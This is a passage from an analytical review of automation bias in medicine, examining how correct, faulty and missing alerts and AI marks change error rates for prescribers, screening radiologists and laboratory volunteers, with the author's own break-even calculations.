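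Alerts also affected where students looked. With correct alerts, about as many students opened the entry for the dangerous medicine as with the software off. With faulty alerts, significantly fewer did, even though students spent a larger share of their time in the reference than they did with correct alerts. A plausible reason is that the false alert sent them to the entry for the safe medicine. Of the experiment's results, this comes closest to showing crowding-out, but students who simply trusted the absence of an alert on the dangerous medicine would have left the same log, so the log can't distinguish between the two explanations.

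Participants often opened the entry that would have revealed the error and still missed it. Thirty-five percent of participants with the software off and 46 percent of those with faulty alerts did this. Among those who looked up the medicine in a false alert, 45.9 percent still withheld it, although the entry contradicted the alert. Human-factors researchers call this "looking but not seeing". A hospital that counted page views as verification would overestimate how much its doctors check.

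Students who caught the error spent slightly more of their time reading than those who missed it (28.4 percent compared with 24.7 percent). *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* concludes that less checking very likely caused more errors. However, the experiment varied the software at random but not the amount of reading, so part of the association could exist because conscientious students both read more and knew more. The paper also acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the effects of checking on the two kinds of error, because the same condition produced both.

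Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera examined cognitive load, the mental effort that a task takes, in a 2018 paper on the same experiment. According to their 2019 summary, students who missed errors had a lower load than those who caught them, while load did not differ between students who followed a false alert and those who rejected it. This counts against the idea that students missed errors because the task overwhelmed them, since they seem to have put in less effort. It is uncertain whether lower effort led students to miss errors or missing errors left them with less to do, because a student who spots an overdose has to look it up and decide how to respond.

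Longer lists imposed a higher load, and students working on them spent a smaller share of their time in the reference (19.5 percent, compared with 33.6 percent for short lists). But they did not miss more errors. The short lists may already have produced as much automation bias as the long ones could.

### How many errors a system must catch

Alerts helped these students a great deal when they were correct and harmed them when they were faulty, so the net effect depends on how often each happens. Let *d* be the share of all dangerous orders that the software flags. If the rates from the experiment held, the share that prescribers miss would be

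8.3*d* + 77.8(1 − *d*) percent

This falls below the 49.1 percent that students missed with the software off when

*d* > (77.8 − 49.1) / (77.8 − 8.3) = 28.7 / 69.5 ≈ 0.41

So the alerts would reduce total misses if they caught more than about 41 percent of errors. The threshold ranges from about 35 to 47 percent when calculated separately for the three types of case. The misses per 1,000 dangerous orders would be as follows.

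| Share flagged | Missed despite an alert | Missed with no alert | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software off | Not applicable | 491 | 491 |
| 20% | 17 | 622 | 639 |
| 40% | 33 | 467 | 500 |
| 60% | 50 | 311 | 361 |
| 80% | 66 | 156 | 222 |
| 95% | 79 | 39 | 118 |

This calculation assumes that trust does not change with accuracy, which is unlikely. The students' software failed for half the patients it checked. Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that people rely more on highly accurate automation, so prescribers with better software might miss more than 77.8 percent of the errors it fails to flag. But even if they missed every unflagged error, the threshold would rise only to (100 − 49.1) / (100 − 8.3), or about 56 percent.

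The assumption that prescribers heed correct alerts matters far more. The students saw few alerts and overrode only 8.3 percent of the correct ones. If doctors tired of alerts and missed 30 percent of the errors the software flagged, it would have to flag 60 percent of errors to match prescribing without software. If they missed more than 49.1 percent of flagged errors, no detection rate would be high enough, because they would do worse with an alert than the students did with no software. Alert fatigue could therefore cancel the software's benefit more completely than trusting the software when it shows no alert could.

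It is also easy to get *d* wrong, because it is the software's share of all dangerous orders flagged, and that total includes orders with risks the software never checks for. Suppose a system flags 90 percent of dangerous interactions and checks for nothing else, but interactions make up only 40 percent of dangerous orders. Then *d* is 36 percent, which is below the threshold. At the experiment's rates, prescribers would miss about 53 percent of all errors, slightly more than with no software. This assumes that their vigilance would drop as much for risks the software doesn't check for as the students' did for errors it missed. The students did not know which types of error the software covered, so they could not have adjusted, and prescribers who knew might do better.

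Almost all of the 69 studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, reported that alerts improved prescribing. But a study that counts only the errors its alerts target could find an improvement even if doctors had begun to miss more errors of other kinds.

The threshold is also uncertain because the 77.8 percent miss rate in the faulty condition may partly reflect crowding-out by false alerts. If prescribers missed only 60 percent of errors when the software was silent, it would break even by flagging 21 percent of errors. The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful and ignores the safe medicines that people withhold after false alerts. In the experiment, each 100 false alerts led to about 57 more withheld medicines than students withheld with the software off. A system that flagged 80 percent of errors would prevent 269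 misses per 1,000 dangerous orders, and about 470 false alerts would cause an equal number of needless withholdings. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the drugs, since withholding an antibiotic for sepsis can do far more harm than withholding a sleeping tablet.

### Doctors with alerts, advice and AI doses

The students were about to become junior doctors, but few had any training in electronic prescribing and most rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* recommends repeating the study with more experienced clinicians. Experiments with qualified doctors support some of the findings, although they test different kinds of computer help.

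*Making electronic prescribing alerts more effective* (Scott, Shah and colleagues, 2011) compared two ways of showing alerts to junior doctors. A modal alert blocks the screen until the doctor responds, while a non-modal one appears without interrupting the work. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication, the experiment used 30 prescribing tasks. Doctors were 11.6 times less likely to make an error with a modal alert than with none, and 3.2 times less likely with a non-modal one.

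Correct modal alerts, which doctors cannot ignore, seem to have helped qualified doctors about as much as correct alerts helped the students in the earlier experiment. If "11.6 times less likely" refers to odds, as such figures often do, the comparable figure for the students is about 10.7. This comparison does not show whether doctors catch a second error that the alert does not mention. A modal alert might make them more likely to miss it, because the alert takes all of their attention until they deal with it.

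Goddard tested 26 practising general practitioners (GPs) for the doctoral thesis behind a 2014 journal article. The GPs chose a prescription for each of 20 simulated patients, then saw the computer's advice and could change their answer. The advice was right for 70 percent of the patients. The GPs' accuracy rose from 50.4 percent before the advice to 58.3 percent after it. They switched from wrong to right in 13.1 percent of cases and from right to wrong in 5.2 percent.

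The GPs switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2 percent of the 520 cases, or about 27 times. That rate understates how persuasive wrong advice can be, because the advice was wrong in only 156 cases. If all the switches followed wrong advice, it misled the GPs in about one in six of those cases. If the GPs' first answers in those cases were right half the time, as they were overall, wrong advice overturned up to about a third of those right answers.

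That is still well below the 64 percent of false alerts that led students to withhold a safe medicine. Experience may explain part of the gap, since GPs with fewer years of practice changed their answers more often. The GPs had also committed themselves to an answer before they saw the advice, which gave them a reason to keep it, while the students met the alert in the middle of their work. On the other hand, Goddard did not let the GPs reread the case after the advice appeared, so that a second look would not improve their answers. This also prevented them from checking the advice against the patient's history as they would in a clinic.

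GPs who had more trust in the simulator, or less confidence in their first choice, changed their answers more often. GPs' general trust in such software made no clear difference. Harder cases also led to more changes, though not to significantly more switches from right to wrong. With only 26 participants and so few switches of that kind, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Goddard had also planned to test time pressure, but too few GPs responded. Because the computer gave advice on every patient, the study concerns compliance with advice and provides no evidence about reliance on the absence of an alert.

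Intensive-care doctors were better at rejecting bad advice in a more realistic setting. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed doses that the doctor believed came from an AI system. For two of the six patients, the researchers had made these doses dangerously high or low.

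The doctors said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out automatically. Including the cases in which they asked for a senior opinion raises the figure to 92 percent. They would also have stopped 29 percent of the safe recommendations. These rates probably overstate how well doctors would catch errors in practice. The unsafe doses were extreme, there was no time limit, and the doctors had already assessed the patient and chosen their own doses. They also knew that nobody had tested the system on patients before its use.

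Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of these doctors looked. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests in one place) on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe, compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation. The screen also showed four explanations of the advice, such as the patient data that had influenced it most. The doctors did not look at these noticeably more when the advice was unsafe, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

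Festor and colleagues also found that doctors did not pay significantly more attention to the chart or the monitor after unsafe advice. If bad advice made doctors more careful about the patient as a whole, they would probably have looked back at the clinical data. Instead, they seem to have compared the advice with a judgment they had already formed. But they had just read the chart and may have had little reason to read it again, so this is only modest evidence against the idea that a flag can prompt a wider search.

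The doctors also had no time limit, so they could have given the screen extra attention without giving less to anything else. To test whether the screen drew attention away from other risks, the researchers would have had to add a second problem, such as a dangerous potassium result that arrived on the chart just as the AI advice appeared. They could then have compared how many doctors noticed the result after safe advice, after unsafe advice and with the screen switched off.

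## Laboratory search tasks with marked and unmarked targets

Searching for a hidden target in a picture allows a better controlled test than prescribing does. The researcher can place the target anywhere and mark it, mark an empty spot, or show no mark. Marking an empty spot reproduces the faulty alerts that Lyell and colleagues used. Showing no mark adds a condition their experiment lacked, in which the system is on but gives no alert. Participants can also search a thousand pictures in a session, whereas the students in that experiment prescribed for nine patients.

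Eye trackers also record the search itself. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* lists the measures they can provide, including how soon the gaze reaches a target, how long it stays there and how much of the image it covers. Asking people where they looked is a poor substitute because, according to *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, they are bad at remembering which areas they have searched.

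### Letters hidden in noise

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) asked 47 untrained observers to look for a T among Ls on a noisy background. Half the displays contained a T. *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images* (Ridley, 2012), a trade-press account with comments from Drew, describes two experiments. In each, half the observers worked unaided and half had an artificial CAD system that marked 75 percent of the Ts and 10 percent of the Ls. The researchers had warned the aided group that the system would sometimes miss a T or mark an L.

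In the first experiment, heavy noise made a T hard to find, but the letters looked quite different, so it was easy to recognise. Observers with marks were better overall at telling targets from non-targets, but they missed unmarked Ts more often than the unaided group missed equivalent ones. Drew told Ridley that the gain on marked targets and the loss on unmarked ones roughly cancelled out. The system marked three Ts for every one it missed, so if the totals balanced, the loss per unmarked T was about three times the gain per marked T. The overall improvement would then have come from fewer false alarms.

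The second experiment had less noise and more similar letters, so a T was easy to see but hard to tell from an L. Here the marks gave no benefit, and observers were not significantly worse at finding unmarked Ts. In both experiments, observers with marks looked at less of the display.

A likely explanation is that heavy noise hides a letter until the gaze lands near it, so people miss a T in a corner they haven't searched. When letters are visible at a glance, skipping a corner matters less, and the hard part is deciding what each letter is. But the second result is weak evidence that marks do no harm. With about 12 people in each group, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting harm only if the effect was at least 1.2 standard deviations. Looking at less of the display isn't always a fault, since someone who goes straight to a marked T has no reason to search the rest.

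Mrs. Hale's gabapentin order has features of both tasks. As in the second experiment, the order is in plain view, and Dr. Reyes has to recognise that the dose is wrong for her. But the kidney result he needs to recognise this may be on another screen. If he never opens that screen, his situation is closer to the first experiment.

The first experiment does not show which effect caused the extra misses. Drew thinks marks pull attention away from unmarked areas, which is crowding-out, but observers who trusted unmarked areas to be empty would have moved their eyes the same way. False marks were also common. If a display held ten Ls and the system marked each independently, 65 percent of displays would have at least one false mark. An unmarked T therefore often competed with a marked L for attention, so the comparison with unaided observers measures both effects together.

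### Why people miss rare targets

A T appeared in half of those displays, but UK breast screening finds cancer in fewer than 1 percent of women. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known demonstration, a 2005 experiment in which participants searched pictures of overlapping objects for a tool. They missed 7 percent of tools when half the pictures contained one, and up to 30 percent when 1 percent did.

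*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent", but their ability to tell targets from distractors did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average. The shift was also larger when participants learned after each trial whether they were right. Radiologists rarely find out so quickly, so laboratory tasks with such feedback may exaggerate the effect.

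People inclined to answer "absent" may demand more evidence before they call something a target, or they may stop searching sooner. Eye tracking supports both possibilities, as Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) explain in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. People often never look directly at the rare targets they miss, and when they do look at one, they are more likely to dismiss it than if such targets were common.

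Dewis and colleagues propose that boredom is the main cause of the low-prevalence effect. They had 60 people search for a coloured T that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of displays, and after a quarter of the trials asked whether their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. The researchers could not assign people to daydream, so the result is less secure than a randomised comparison. If it is right, even a false mark could help by bringing a bored searcher's attention back to the image.

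### Marks on mammograms with rare cancers

Kunar and colleagues ran five experiments, each with 24 untrained participants, using real mammograms from women without cancer. They pasted pictures of masses onto some of the images. Participants pressed one key if they saw a mass and another if they did not, and could correct a mistaken keypress on the next trial. In the experiments with marks, the marks were red boxes that appeared with the image. Of the masses, 60 percent had a box around them, 20 percent had a box somewhere else in the breast, and 20 percent had no box. About a quarter of the images with no mass also had a box. The researchers told participants that a mass, if there was one, would probably have a box around it, but that the box could be missing or in the wrong place.

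In the first two experiments, participants looked for a single cancer they had already seen. In the other three, they looked for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign. The table gives the percentage of cancers they missed. Its last column averages the three conditions with the system on, weighted by how often each occurred.

| Task, and share of images with a target | No system | System on, no box | Box in the wrong place | Box on the cancer | All cancers, system on |
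|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One familiar cancer, 2% | 10.2 | 25.8 | 14.8 | 5.6 | 11.5 |
| One familiar cancer, 50% | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Eight possible masses, 4% | 20.0 | 16.3 | 24.4 | 3.0 | 9.9 |
| Eight possible masses, 50% | 8.5 | 13.5 | 24.8 | 2.1 | 8.9 |
| Eight possible masses, 50%, no rare-target sessions | 8.5 | 14.6 | 17.7 | 2.6 | 8.0 |

In every row of the table, a box on the cancer helped participants find it. But the system substantially reduced total misses in only one row, where rare targets could be any of eight masses. It halved misses there, but participants also reported a mass in about 36 percent of the images that had none, compared with 13 percent without the system. They may have missed fewer cancers partly because they said "present" more often.

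These experiments include a condition in which the system marks nothing, so the two effects can be calculated separately, which the prescribing data did not allow. When the familiar cancer was rare, reliance on silence added about 16 percentage points to the miss rate (25.8 − 10.2), and crowding-out subtracted 11 (14.8 − 25.8). People were therefore more likely to find the cancer when the system put a box in the wrong place than when it showed no box, but still somewhat less likely than people with no system.

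The obvious explanation is that participants searched more carefully when they saw a box. When the familiar cancer was rare, they spent an average of 748 milliseconds on cancer-free images with a box and 669 milliseconds on those without one. They also had a good reason to keep looking, because an unmarked cancer was three times as likely in images with a false box, meaning one that did not contain a cancer. Of the 1,190 images with a false box, 20 had a cancer elsewhere (1.7 percent), compared with 20 of the 3,750 images with no box (0.5 percent). A real system's false marks might not indicate a higher chance of an unmarked cancer, in which case the extra care would be less justified and might not last.

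With eight possible masses, the pattern reversed. Participants missed more masses when a box was in the wrong place than when there was no box, and across these experiments the difference was larger than chance would explain. For rare cancers, the miss rate was 24.4% with a misplaced box and 16.3% with no box, a difference of about 8 percentage points. Images with a false box were again three times as likely to contain a mass elsewhere, but participants spent no longer on mass-free images when they had a false box. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people struggle to hold many targets in mind and so rely on the box. That would fit the cueing account, in which a flag draws attention whether or not it is right.

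### Hits that may not be hits

The figures for misplaced boxes probably understate the harm. Participants said whether a mass was present but not where it was. Someone who mistook ordinary tissue inside the box for a mass, and missed the cancer outside it, would still have been marked correct.

A simple correction gives an idea of how much this matters. Let *u* be the share of cancers that people fail to see, and *g* the chance that they say "present" anyway. Then:

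recorded misses = *u*(1 − *g*)

The false-alarm rate on images with no mass is an estimate of *g*. For rare cancers in the task with eight possible masses, it was 47.0 percent with a box and 32.2 percent without one. This gives a *u* of 24.4 / 0.530, or 46 percent, when the box was in the wrong place, and 16.3 / 0.678, or 24 percent, when there was no box. Without the system, *u* was 20.0 / 0.869, or 23 percent. By these estimates, crowding-out rises to about 22 points and reliance on silence almost disappears.

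The correction assumes too simply that people either see a mass or guess, and the size of the result depends heavily on one group of participants who gave many false alarms. Participants in the last experiment gave far fewer false alarms, and the same calculation there puts crowding-out at about 4 points and reliance on silence at about 6. In the task with the single familiar cancer, participants rarely gave false alarms, so the correction changes almost nothing and the benefit of a misplaced box is probably real.

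In the fourth experiment, participants who said "present" also tried to name the type of mass. They correctly identified 74 percent of cancers when the image had no box, but only 60 percent when a box was in the wrong place. Kunar and colleagues suspect that people assumed any mass outside the box was benign. If so, they should have identified benign masses outside the box more accurately than usual, but their accuracy on those was slightly lower too (70 percent, compared with 74 percent with no box). If some "present" responses were real detections and others were guesses prompted by the box, that would explain both declines.

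Kunar and colleagues conclude that people missed more masses when the system's box was misplaced or missing than when they had no system. This is true of misplaced boxes in every row of the table, but not of missing boxes when the target was rare and could be any of eight masses. In that condition, participants missed 16.3 percent of cancers, compared with 20.0 percent unaided. The comparisons with no system are also between different groups of 24 people, so modest differences between the groups could have shifted the results in either direction.

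### How rarity changes reliance on silence

Reliance on the absence of a mark for the familiar cancer was 1 point when half the images contained that cancer and 16 points when 2 percent did. Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, likewise found that ordinary marks reduced detection of unmarked targets more when targets were rare. They found no such reduction with an interactive system, which can hide its marks until the reader asks for them.

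Part of this could be the low-prevalence effect itself. When a system marks most cancers, cancer is even rarer among the unmarked images. In the familiar-cancer task, 2 percent of all images contained a cancer, compared with 0.5 percent of those with no box. People who noticed this would probably search the unmarked images less, even if they had no particular faith in the system. The pooled results of Caruso and colleagues are consistent with this, since larger differences in prevalence produced larger shifts towards "absent" responses.

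Researchers could test this by adding an unaided group that sees cancers in only 0.5 percent of images. If that group also missed about 26 percent of the cancers, rarity alone could explain the result. If it missed fewer, the difference would measure trust in the system. The remedy depends on the cause, because teaching people that the software makes mistakes would do little for someone who had only learned that unmarked images are nearly always clear.

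Rarity cannot fully explain the misses, however. In the task with eight possible masses, masses were also rarer in images without a box (1.1 percent, compared with 4 percent overall), yet participants using the system missed no more cancers than those without it.

### From volunteers to clinicians

The number of cancers that volunteers miss is a poor guide to how many a radiologist would miss, because the volunteers spend less than three seconds on a mammogram on average and their mistakes harm nobody. Kunar and colleagues acknowledge that training may also protect against misleading marks. But training doesn't seem to remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* says the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in its size between professionals and novices.

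The artificial images also change the task. Kunar and colleagues made each mass easy to see once a person looked at it, so most misses probably came from incomplete search. Some real cancers are faint or resemble normal tissue, and a radiologist can look straight at one and dismiss it. Marks that mainly change where people look might have less effect on such errors.

*Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* notes that marks seem to do the most harm when they appear together with the image, which is how Kunar and colleagues showed the box. The wording of a system's advice can also change how many rare cancers people find, according to *The message matters*.

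The most important gap for Mrs. Hale's case is that no image contained more than one target. These experiments can show how a false mark affects the search for a real target, but not how people search after a correct mark, when they may feel finished. Every target was also of a kind that the system normally marked, so the experiments did not test how people search for risks that a system never screens for. A version with two masses on some images, one of them a type that participants know the system ignores, would address both gaps.

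## Radiologists and pathologists reading images with AI marks

Unlike the volunteers who searched for pasted-in masses, screening radiologists have years of practice, and they know that a woman whose cancer they overlook may not have another scan for years. The best recent evidence suggests that this experience doesn't protect them much when a mark is missing.

### Cancers that the AI missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms unaided while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they judged the same 60 with a commercial AI system, which marked any region it scored 10 or more on a suspicion scale from 0 to 100. The researchers had chosen the mammograms so that the AI would often be wrong. Of the 40 mammograms with cancer,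 the AI marked the cancer in 26 and missed it in 14. It also put a false mark on 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the AI, or from ten cancers found to five or six. On the 14 mammograms with false marks, median specificity rose from 21 to 39 percent, or from three mammograms correctly passed to five or six. If readers had simply believed the marks, specificity should have fallen. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy woman's mammogram on which the AI placed three marks. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it unaided, and two did with the AI.

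Every reader worked unaided first, so anything else that changed between the two rounds could have affected the results. Memory is an unlikely explanation, because remembering a case should make its cancer easier to find. But the readers may have become less willing to recall women for more tests, whatever the AI showed, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, as happened here. Recalls fell by 32 points for cancers the AI missed and by 18 points for healthy women with false AI marks. If a general reluctance to recall caused the whole 18-point fall, and lowered recalls for the missed cancers by the same amount, only about 14 of the 32 points would be specific to those cancers.

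This subtraction is rough. False marks might have increased recalls, which would hide some of the general reluctance. But the AI gave the marks on that healthy woman's mammogram scores of only 10 to 35, and readers may have taken such low scores to mean that a suspicious-looking area was harmless. If so, the AI would have caused much of the 18-point fall too. Reversing the order for half of the readers would have settled this.

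*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi and colleagues, 2004) reported an earlier experiment, with an older CAD system, that avoided the problem of order. Twenty readers judged 60 sets of mammograms with the computer's output in view. Half of the sets contained cancer, and the output was wrong for half of those cancers. Nineteen other readers judged the same mammograms without CAD. The readers with CAD found fewer cancers on average, and the gap was widest for cancers that CAD had not marked correctly. Differences between the two groups could explain some of this gap, but not the result of Taib and colleagues, who compared each reader with himself or herself. The two designs have different weaknesses, yet both studies found an effect in the same direction, so missing marks probably do make experienced readers miss cancers.

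### What an unusual set of cases can show

In the mammograms that Taib and colleagues chose, the AI marked only 65 percent of the cancers (26 of 40) and put false marks on 70 percent of the mammograms without cancer (14 of 20). Trusting it on these cases would probably make a reader less accurate. As with prescribing alerts, the net effect in a clinic depends on how often the system is wrong.

Suppose an AI system misses a share *k* of all cancers, and readers find 32 points fewer of those than they would alone. Overall sensitivity then falls by 32*k* points. To make up the loss, readers must find more of the cancers that the AI marks, by

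32*k* / (1 − *k*) points

When the AI misses a cancer, readers' detection rate drops by 32 points. To offset that, their detection rate for the cancers it marks has to rise by 3.6 points if the AI misses 10 percent of cancers, and by about 17 points if it misses 35 percent, as it did in the test set. The drop could therefore be acceptable in a system that misses few cancers but a serious fault in one that misses many.

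Two-thirds of the women in the test set had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in UK screening. Kunar and colleagues found that volunteers relied on the absence of a mark much more when a familiar cancer was rare, so readers might rely on it more in a real clinic. The readers also had little experience of working with AI, which could have made them either too trusting or too wary. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser says that people who are used to a good system may not notice when a software update makes it worse.

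### Small changes in where readers looked

On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Mammograms with no marks took a median of 25 seconds to read, and over that time the difference is less than one fixation. A change this small could explain the lost cancers only if the missing fixation would often have landed on the tumour. Readers may instead have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because it had no mark. An average over the whole mammogram can't show which happened. The change is also statistically fragile (p = 0.03) because there were four types of case and at least two measures of gaze to compare.

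The published accounts disagree about which mammograms showed a second change, a drop in the average fixation from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie reports it for the cancers that the AI missed. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, likewise writes that readers spent less time looking at cases with cancer, and that this explained the mechanism. But the abstract by Taib and colleagues reports the shorter fixations for mammograms with false marks, and Hall quotes the researchers as describing "a quicker, more superficial review" of those marks. The researchers' own words are the better evidence. Readers therefore made fewer fixations when the AI had missed a cancer, and their fixations were shorter when it had marked a mammogram falsely.

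This correction changes how to interpret the eye tracking. The shorter fixations went with better decisions, since readers wrongly recalled fewer of the women who had false marks. They may have recognised harmless tissue quickly. Looking less was a sign of trouble in one kind of case and perhaps of efficiency in the other, so gaze alone is a poor measure of how careful a reader is.

The explanation for the fall in sensitivity also depends on whether the missed cancers had marks elsewhere in the same mammogram. If none did, readers were treating the absence of marks as a sign that there was no cancer. If some did, those marks may also have drawn attention away from the cancer. Neither the abstract nor the press coverage shows which happened, and the researchers' comment that the AI "failed to highlight the correct area", which Hall also quotes, fits both possibilities. Stray marks were probably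 common, because the display threshold was 10 out of 100. They also took up reading time, since mammograms with four or more marks took 34 seconds to read, nine seconds more than those with none. Splitting the 14 missed cancers into those with and without a mark elsewhere would give a first estimate of each effect, although the groups would be small.

The researchers advise manufacturers to reduce missed cancers, because readers seem able to dismiss false marks, but not to add marks, because marks slow readers down. These aims conflict unless the AI itself improves. The system already showed every region with a score of 10 or more, so the cancers it missed must have scored below 10, and lowering the threshold to catch them would also add many more false marks.

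### Better results from a narrower search

A similar experiment had a much more favourable result. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues asked 12 screening radiologists to read 150 mammography examinations both unaided and with an AI system that scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100. Half of the examinations were cancer cases.

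| Measure | Unaided | With AI | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (AUC) | 0.93 | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time until the first look at the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |

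The AUC, the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case, rose clearly. The changes in sensitivity, specificity and reading time could be due to chance, although the radiologists found 50 more cancers with the AI over 900 readings.

The radiologists looked at less of the breast with the AI but still judged it better. This may be partly because skipping normal tissue does no harm, and the marks seem to have helped them more with interpreting the lesion than with finding it. They first looked at the lesion within about four seconds with or without the AI, but spent a second longer looking at it when they had the AI.

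The average can also hide a loss. Suppose radiologists working alone find 82 percent of cancers, both among those the AI would mark and among those it would not, and the AI marks 90 percent of cancers.

| Cancers | Share of all cancers | Found unaided | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the AI | 90% | 82% | 92% |
| Missed by the AI | 10% | 82% | 50% |
| All | 100% | 82% | 87.8% |

In this invented example, radiologists' sensitivity for the cancers that the AI misses falls by 32 percentage points, the same drop that Taib and colleagues measured. Yet their overall sensitivity rises by nearly six points, about as much as Gommers and colleagues observed. The two experiments are therefore compatible. Gommers and colleagues mostly measured the benefit of an AI system that is usually right, while Taib and colleagues included many cases that the AI got wrong.

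In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, Gommers said that low scores probably reassured radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases. Her explanation therefore includes some reliance on the AI not flagging a risk, although a low score is more explicit than the absence of a mark and so perhaps more reassuring. She acknowledged that relying too much on wrong output could lead to missed cancers, but considered the risk fairly low because AI reads mammograms about as well as radiologists do. Accuracy makes such errors less frequent but not less harmful when they occur, and it may make people less likely to catch them.

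AI sometimes lowers sensitivity. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, another experiment with an unusually high share of cancers, readers with AI had 7 percent lower sensitivity and 28 percent higher specificity. They also took 13 seconds per examination instead of 21. As in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the readers missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that AI can make people less ready to recall a woman. The faster reading is harder to interpret, because the times cover only the period until readers decided whether to flag the examination, and in an earlier study cited in the paper, readers took longer with AI (72 seconds, compared with 63).

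Many screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared radiologists with an AI system as the first reader. They caught similar shares of cancers, 84.3 percent for the radiologists and 83.6 percent for the AI. The second reader's decision raised the share to 90.7 percent when a radiologist had read first, but only to 85.2 percent when the AI had.

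The second readers may have searched less carefully after the AI had found nothing. They may also have overruled more of its correct flags, especially since it raised many more false alarms than the radiologists did. Or the cancers the AI missed may have been harder for a person to see than those another radiologist missed. The comparison also didn't include readers working alone, so it can only show whether second readers do better after a colleague than after an AI.

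### A marked nodule and an unmarked fracture

Readers of screening mammograms look almost only for possible breast cancer, which is also what the AI detects. A chest radiograph can show dozens of problems, so it is a better place to look for crowding-out. Suppose Dr. Reyes orders a chest radiograph because Mrs. Hale's infection might be pneumonia, and the hospital's AI marks a nodule in her lung. She also has a broken rib, which this AI does not check for. The mark might make the radiologist less likely to report the broken rib.

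The standard way to study such cases is to take images that contain a real abnormality, add a simulated lung nodule, and test whether radiologists become worse at detecting the original abnormality. Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues (2012) applied this method to CT scans in *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography*. Early studies of chest radiographs without computer marks found that radiologists detected the other abnormalities less accurately when a nodule was present, as satisfaction of search predicts.

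In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum and Caldwell then tested what happens when a computer marks the nodule. The loss in detection of other abnormalities did not differ significantly from the loss in the earlier experiments (P = 0.52). Even marks that always pointed to a real nodule did not protect radiologists from these misses, though they did not clearly make the problem worse.

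This null result helps to separate the effect of the software from the effect of the discovery. If Mrs. Hale's radiologist would have spotted the nodule anyway, the rib was already at risk of being overlooked, and the mark may add little to that risk. If the radiologist would have missed the nodule, the mark creates the risk by drawing attention to the nodule. The result doesn't rule out an additional effect of the mark, because the experiments compared were carried out at different times and a high P value shows only that the data are compatible with no difference.

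The radiologists seemed to need more certainty before reporting an abnormality when they had the marks (P = 0.052). Berbaum and Caldwell thought this might mean they were searching less for other abnormalities. *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, a later experiment by Berbaum and Krupinski with added nodules and no software, gives reason to doubt this. The nodules had no effect on how accurately radiologists detected other abnormalities (P = 0.93), but made them more reluctant to report those abnormalities (P < 0.001). The radiologists spent as long on each image with the nodules as without them (P = 0.58), so the reluctance did not come from a shorter search.

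Detection accuracy and willingness to report can change independently. A hypothetical radiologist rates possible fractures from 0 to 100 and reports any above 50. After finding a nodule, she gives the same ratings but reports only those above 65. She can still tell fractures from normal bone equally well, and she will report fewer fractures that don't exist. But if she rated Mrs. Hale's fractured rib at 60, she would now leave it out of the report. A study that finds no change in accuracy is therefore only partly reassuring, because radiologists may still be reporting fewer real fractures.

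Berbaum and Krupinski reanalysed the early studies and found the same reluctance, as well as the loss of accuracy those studies had reported. They could not explain why the loss had since disappeared, but they suspected changes in how radiologists train and work. The older results may therefore overstate how much accuracy radiologists lose today.

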